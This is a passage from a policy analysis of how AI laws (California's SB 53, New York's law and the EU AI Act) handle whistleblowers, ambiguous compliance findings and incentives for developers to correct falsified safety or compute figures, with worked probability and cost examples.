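A falsehood is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If each person who knows has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will is 41% with five people and 99.5% with 50. At 1% each, these chances fall to 5% and 39%. In practice the decisions are not independent, because one dismissal can deter everyone else from reporting. A changed test score may involve only two or three people, while a secret training run on thousands of chips needs many more.

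SB 53 adds special protection for "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as someone being injured because a developer lost control of a model. This protection doesn't cover many of the people likely to know about a false figure, because they have other jobs.

| False figure | Who would probably know | Covered employee under SB 53? |
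|---|---|---|
| A changed score on a weapons-related test | The testers and whoever wrote the report | Probably |
| Unreported runs of a mathematics test | The testers and the engineers who manage the computers | Probably not |
| An understated training compute total | The training team and the staff who pay the cloud bills | Probably not |
| An undeclared data centre | Buyers, builders and technicians | Probably not |

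A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true but does not have to be right. If the employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation.

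Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law. An accountant who finds the missing cloud bills therefore has some protection, but SB 53's anonymous channel and special rule on evidence do not apply. The list of protected recipients also excludes journalists and the public.

New York's current text has no section on whistleblowers, although the earlier version described by the National Law Review banned retaliation. Employees there have to rely on general employment law.

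The EU's AI Office has opened an online whistleblower tool, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that it keeps submissions confidential. The tool could help an employee in California alert the Commission without being identified, but confidentiality may not hide who made the report if only three people know the facts. If the developer found out and dismissed the employee, the EU could do little.

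Under securities law, the SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects if their information leads to more than $1 million in penalties. None of the three AI laws provides such a reward, and a share of California's maximum penalty would do little to compensate someone for losing a well-paid job.

### Responding to an ambiguous finding

A tip or a failed check may have an innocent explanation, so a regulator needs responses between doing nothing and imposing a fine. The AI Act has close counterparts to the clarification, inspection and shutdown that Baker and colleagues describe for data centres.

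| Response | For the 66% score | For unexplained chip-hours | Power under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Ask how the developer calculated it | Ask for the utilisation and any idle periods | Informal dialogue or an Article 91 request |
| Focused inspection | Examine the log of that test | Compare job records with cloud bills | A more detailed Article 91 request |
| More intrusive access | Repeat the test on the model | Re-run parts of the training | Article 92 evaluation, if access to the model is enough |
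| Pause | Stop offering the model | Switch off the chips | Restriction or withdrawal of a model, but no express power to switch off chips |

Asking developers for clarification first spares most honest ones an inspection. Suppose a regulator has 100 ambiguous findings, five of which come from falsified reports. Clarification resolves 80 of the 95 honest cases and wrongly clears one falsified case. Of the remaining 19 cases, four (21%) are falsified. Inspecting the logs then clears 13 of the 15 honest cases and none of the falsified ones, which leaves six cases, four of them falsified. More intrusive access is much easier to justify for these six than for the original 100.

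Asking for clarification first warns a dishonest developer, who can alter the log before the inspection. The regulator could request a fingerprint of the log with its first question, so that any later change would be visible. It could also skip this step if an employee had reported that colleagues were deleting records.

Some developers may refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation and as grounds for presuming that the developer is hiding something, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The AI Act already allows fines for refusing access to a model. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years, but gives the state no specific power to test a model.

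A pause can harm an honest developer. If chip time is worth $2 an hour, switching off a data centre with 20,000 chips for a week costs about $6.7 million. A regulator should therefore set an end date and state what evidence would let the developer resume.

### Making correction cheaper than concealment

When a developer discovers its own mistake, it compares the cost of correcting it with the risk of hiding it. Suppose a correction would cost €1 million in lost sales and lead to a €1 million fine, while hiding the mistake carries a 5% chance of a €30 million fine. Correcting it would cost €2 million, compared with an expected €1.5 million for hiding it, so a developer that considers only money will say nothing. If the regulator waives the fine for voluntary corrections, correcting the mistake costs only €1 million, which is less than the expected cost of hiding it.

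The current laws partly encourage developers to correct their mistakes. The Commission must consider how long an infringement lasted, so an early correction should reduce the fine. California and New York let developers amend their reports of safety incidents when they learn more. But neither state's ban expressly requires a developer to correct a published statement it later finds to be false.

This matters for the head of testing who finds the mistyped 66% a week after publication. The company could argue that it made the original statement in good faith and has made no new one since. That argument would fail once the company knowingly repeated the figure in another report. A fixed deadline for corrections, such as 30 days after discovery, would require the company to correct the error even if it never repeated the figure.

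Leniency could also encourage carelessness, or let a developer publish an inflated score for a product launch and quietly correct it later. A waiver should therefore apply only if the developer publishes the correction prominently and before anyone asks about the figure. The developer should still have to give up what it earned from the mistake.

Regulators can look for patterns in the corrections too. If honest errors are equally likely to raise or lower a score, the chance that ten in a row raise it is about one in a thousand. Staff who recheck only disappointing scores could produce the same pattern without intending to deceive, so regulators would still have to find out how the company checks its results.
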